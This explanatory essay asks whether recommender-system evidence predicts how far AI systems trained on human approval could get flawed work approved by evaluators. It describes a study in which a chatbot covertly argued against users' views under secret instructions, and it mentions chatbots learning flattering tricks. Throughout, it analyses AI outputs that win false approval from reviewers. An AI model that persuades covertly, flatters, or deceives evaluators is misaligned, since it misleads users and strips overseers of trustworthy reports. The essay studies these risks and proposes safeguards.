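When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decay limits how much a conversation can influence an election held months later, but it hardly helps an evaluator, who usually judges an output minutes after reading it, when the effect is near its peak.

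The recommender record contains almost no evidence about this comparison. Even when a ranker chooses a video by a champion debater, it can't answer a viewer's objection with six new facts a second later.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both slow, recommender-like influence and a single persuasive conversation in one experiment. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. The other participants had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot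 that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation partly because there were few opportunities to make them. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Adjusting for the people whom the covert arguments never reached roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, but that is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People who were likely to bring up suitable topics got more than twice as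 many covert arguments as others, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

Length and recency probably account for some of the remaining difference. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in the open one. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. This suggests that the effect fades, though Velez and colleagues caution against reading the comparison as causal.

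Users in the covert persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it any less during the eight weeks.

Based on the recommender record, we would have expected hints spread over eight weeks to have a small effect, but not that one open conversation would have a 21-point effect. If anything, we would have expected too much from the hints, since about seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed had moved some users' political views by 0.12 standard deviations. With similar people and the same topic, the conversation had about ten times the effect of the hints. An evaluator's situation is much more like the conversation, because evaluators have to read what they judge, the output is about the very thing they are deciding, and they decide immediately afterward.

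### From opinions to verdicts

Changing a voter's mind is still different from getting a false report past a reviewer. Whether to adopt universal basic income has no established correct answer, so someone who is won over by a good argument for it may be reasonable, whereas approving a false report is always an error. The participants in these trials also had no duty to check anything and lost nothing by being wrong. A reviewer may have test results and a second opinion to consult, and a job to protect.

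The scales differ as well. The effect of persuasion on verdicts depends on how close the evaluators already were to approving. Suppose reviewers rate how likely a flawed report is to be sound, from 0 to 100, and approve it above 50. If their ratings average 40 with a standard deviation of 25, about 34% of them approve. A persuasive cover note that adds 10 points to every rating raises the approval rate to 50%. If the flaw is glaring, so that ratings average 10 with a standard deviation of 10, the same 10 points raise the approval rate from almost zero to about 0.1%. Hackenburg and colleagues saw something similar at the midpoint of their scale. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

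These trials probably overstate the danger for work that the evaluator can test. For work that nobody can test, such as a forecast or a long-term plan, an evaluator is in much the same position as the voter, so the figures are a better guide. They may even be too low for such work, because most of the models were not trained to persuade, and none had practised on the particular people it had to convince.

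The strongest test would give a current model all the information it needs, reward it for the approval of skilled reviewers, let those reviewers use their usual tools, and count the faulty work they approve. Each of these experiments lacks at least one of these elements. Wen and colleagues come closest with their programming task, where the judges could run the code, but their models had 7 billion parameters and are now more than two years old.

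The trials against experts suggest a precaution that a company could try now. If an AI system persuades mainly by supplying more claims than a person can weigh, the company can limit the length of what the system submits, or have reviewers check a few randomly chosen claims before they read the argument. A 50-word limit would be useless for a safety report, but a reviewer with an hour is better placed to judge three pages than three hundred, even if every page is equally persuasive.

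## How much weight to give the recommender record

Most of the differences between recommenders and AI systems judged by people make one a weaker guide to the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much weaker:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before it × P(evidence if H is true) / P(evidence if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves a belief unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the belief should move.

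H is the claim that capable AI can find outputs that reliably win false approval. Suppose someone starts undecided, giving H a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. This and the other probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

### What the differences do to each inference

The reassuring inference starts from recommenders' modest gains. If recommenders were like AI systems optimized against human evaluators in every way that matters, they should have found the same weaknesses, so modest gains would be surprising if H were true. Suppose modest gains have a probability of 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false. Even odds on H would then fall to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which is a probability of 20%.

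The differences make modest gains less surprising under H. People might be easy to fool with text written specially for them, and recommenders would still have had modest effects because they couldn't write such text. If considerations like this raise the probability of modest gains under H to 0.6, the odds on H fall only to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

The alarming inference relies on another fact, that recommenders learned to promote clickbait. If the two kinds of system were alike, this fact might have a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, which would raise the probability of H from 50% to 80%. But clickbait could easily work on people scrolling on a phone even if careful evaluators were hard to fool. Raising the 0.2 to 0.6 for this reason gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and the probability of H rises only to 57%.

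Dividing the logarithms of these ratios gives the share of weight the record keeps, relative to the weight it would have if the systems were alike. For the reassuring inference, ln 0.75 / ln 0.25 is 0.21, or about a fifth. The share is the same for the alarming inference.

Someone who accepts both facts has to multiply their ratios, which gives 0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1 and leaves H at 50%. This assumes that neither fact makes the other more likely once we know whether H is true. Both facts come from the same platforms, so that assumption may not hold, and the answer is only rough.

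### Where a figure like 0.6 could come from

Physicists face a similar problem with Hawking radiation, the faint heat that black holes should give off. They can't detect it from a real black hole, so they look for an equivalent effect in fluids that flow too fast for sound to escape. In the model that Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues present in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), finding this effect raises confidence about black holes only by supporting an assumption that applies to both systems and is still in doubt. Without such an assumption, the fluid experiment provides no evidence about black holes, even though the same equations describe both.

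For recommenders, the shared assumption could be that people have large weaknesses that affect them both as users and as evaluators. I'll call this assumption S and give it a 50% chance.

| | If S is true | If S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of modest recommender gains | 0.5 | 0.9 |

H can be true without S, because an AI system might exploit something that no recommender could reach, such as one reviewer's habits. Modest gains are possible even if S is true, because recommenders may have failed to find the weaknesses. With S starting at 50%, it is 75% likely if H is true and 25% likely if H is false, so

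P(modest gains if H is true) = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6

P(modest gains if H is false) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8

These figures lowered the probability of H to 43%. In the model, if a second platform independently found equally modest gains, the probability would fall to 37%, and after five platforms it would be about 28%. It could never fall below 25%, however many platforms reported, because that is the probability of H if S is false. Dardashti and colleagues call this levelling off saturation. Real platforms use similar methods and copy one another, so each new one adds less evidence than the model assumes.

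Dardashti and colleagues also prove that physicists learn less about black holes from an analogue they already understand well. Likewise, another A/B test on a mature ranker adds little evidence about AI systems optimized against human evaluators if the ranker's engineers could have guessed the result.

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) disputes this approach, arguing that such experiments can confirm only the model of the analogue itself. Whether or not that is right about black holes, no number of experiments on YouTube's viewers can establish that evaluators resemble viewers, because that requires evidence from evaluators.

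### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes at most one input from the 43% example.

| Starting probability of H | Modest gains if H is true | Modest gains if H is false | H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 50% | **0.2** | 0.8 | 20% |
| 50% | **0.4** | 0.8 | 33% |
| 50% | **0.8** | 0.8 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.6 | **0.7** | 46% |
| 50% | 0.6 | **0.95** | 39% |
| **20%** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 16% |
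| **80%** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 75% |

The starting probability affects the result most, and it has to come from a source other than recommenders. How much the recommender record changes that probability depends mainly on the chance of modest gains if H is true, so people who disagree about the comparison should focus their argument there. The chance of modest gains if H is false matters less because it is high on any reasonable view.

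The result also depends on what counts as a modest gain. If the evidence is only that single updates to a well-tuned ranker add less than 1%, almost everyone would have expected it whether or not H is true. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.8 would then be more suitable, and they leave the probability of H at 48%.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes an extreme version of this problem in arguments about human extinction. Another year without a catastrophe fits both the theory that AI will kill everyone and the theory that it won't, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and people keep the beliefs they started with. The essay contrasts this with asteroid risk, which routine observations bear on directly. False approval is more like asteroid risk, because a company can measure it directly by planting errors.

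### Mistakes in using the record

It is safer to estimate the combined effect of the differences between recommenders and AI systems than to give each difference a multiplier and multiply them together. Suppose someone concludes from recommenders that 1% of an AI system's bad outputs would get past a reviewer. They triple this because the system writes its own text, triple it again because it can identify the reviewer, and triple it once more because it has learned about persuasion, which gives 27%. But all three differences contribute to one ability, writing something that will convince a particular reader. If that ability triples the rate, the answer is 3%. The three could also have a larger effect together than separately, since identifying the reviewer is of little use to a system that can't write.

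Counting differences isn't a good way to weigh the recommender record either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lists "the more differences, the weaker the analogy" among common textbook guidelines, but explains that many differences are irrelevant and that there is no fixed way to count them. Working conditions, for example, could count as one difference or as four (pay, time, instructions and software). The entry also warns that the choice of what to mention is partisan, because advocates of an analogy highlight similarities and critics highlight differences. In this debate, someone who expects danger may mention that text is written for one reader but leave out the auditor who checks the work afterwards, while someone who doesn't may do the reverse.

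A formal procedure protects only partly against this. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts listed past cases, rated how similar each was to the new one and matched the outcomes, and an administrator then derived the forecast. Across eight real conflicts, these forecasts predicted people's decisions correctly 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who didn't use the procedure, which was little better than chance. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest, were right 60% of the time.

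Green and Armstrong later applied a similar method to alarm about global warming, using 26 past alarms. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman, who knew two of these alarms well, disputes how they coded both. For example, he says they coded warnings about radon in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saved lives, although experts believed it caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States. A commenter noticed that Green and Armstrong had coded none of the 26 alarms as having an accurate forecast. A mechanical rule for combining cases can't correct for bias in how the cases were chosen.

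In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks companies that want to use results from earlier trials in the analysis of a new one to set their rules for including evidence before they search for it, and to document how they avoided favouring the studies that suited them. Anyone weighing the recommender record could similarly write down every difference between recommenders and AI systems optimized against human evaluators, and the direction of each difference, before looking up the results.

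A subtler error is to treat an uninformative record as evidence of danger. If recommenders would have had modest effects whether or not evaluators are easy to fool, the reassuring inference fails, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of H returns to its starting value. Someone who began at 10% should return to 10%, not move to 50% on the grounds that nobody knows. Modest effects would be evidence of danger only if they were more likely when H is true than when it is false, and none of the differences between recommenders and AI systems implies that.

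Finally, people can change the reference class until they find one that fits. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. He argues that this affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One person had dismissed the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence as another belief in a coming new world, a class with an alleged success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with farming and industry, which did transform growth.

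The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the risk that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. Different ways of combining them give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The class of species that died out because a much more capable species arose has a weighted average of 6.7%, more than 1,000 times the average for known threats to humanity such as asteroids. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean for the species class lowers its figure to 0.5%.

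There are many other comparisons to try. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies that people have used for AI. If someone tried five classes of comparison, and each had an independent 30% chance of seeming to support their view, at least one would do so 83% of the time.

Freitas-Groff still defends the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a full list at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. There is also some evidence for using many cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that for private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies worked better than a few the decision-maker already knew. Recommenders are a single familiar analogy, so that result favours considering examinations, audits and inspections alongside them. This differs from swapping classes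 as long as the person reports every class they tried, including those that didn't help.

### When to give the record more weight

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the accuracy of a forecast from past cases depends on how similar the process behind those cases is to the one behind the new event. Insurers can predict car accidents well enough because next year's accidents happen in much the same way as last year's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. False approval is much more ordinary than extinction, and for some AI systems the process that produces it closely resembles the one at a recommender company.

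The closest match to a recommender is a chatbot trained on ratings from millions of its users, because it gets much the same kind of feedback. The recommender record gives reason to expect such a chatbot to learn tricks that please many users at once, as ChatGPT did in April 2025. It also gives some reason to doubt that any single trick will work overwhelmingly well on everyone. The match is imperfect because a chatbot can write its own text for the users who are easiest to exploit.

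Training on the choices of paid, anonymous annotators resembles recommender optimization less closely. The annotators follow instructions, but the model still has to learn what works on people in general.

The record deserves the least weight when a single expert makes a high-stakes decision, such as whether an AI-written safety analysis for a chemical plant is sound. The system can tailor its writing to that expert, but the expert has tools, time and a professional reason to look for mistakes. The recommender record has no close equivalent to either condition, so it gives little reason for reassurance or alarm.

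In this table, H is a hypothesis about the evaluators in each row, and its starting probability is 50%. The probability of seeing modest gains is always 0.8 if H is false, and is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 if H is true. For clickbait, the values for true and false are swapped.

| Who judges the AI system | H after modest gains | H after clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of users | 33% | 67% |
| Paid, anonymous annotators | 43% | 57% |
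| One expert | 48% | 52% |

The recommender record shouldn't get more weight just because it is large. The FDA's draft warns that in trials of children's medicines, adult results used at full weight would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those showed. It recommends discounting the adult data and describes methods that discount it further when the two sets of results disagree. Billions of clicks leave almost no random error in an estimate of what people click, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about whether clicking resembles approving. A few hundred verdicts from the actual reviewers can be more informative. If a company tested its own reviewers and got a result three times as likely under H as otherwise, the probability of H would rise from 43% to 69%, a much larger change than the recommender record made.

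The weight given to the recommender record sometimes doesn't change the decision. Suppose a false approval of the safety analysis would cost $10 million, and the chance of one is 10% if H is true and zero if H is false. A second, independent review costs $50,000 and would catch half of these mistakes. The review would save an average of $500,000 if H is true, so it is worth buying whenever the probability of H is above 10%. The company should buy it whether it gives recommenders full weight and puts H at 20%, or discounts them and puts H at 43%.
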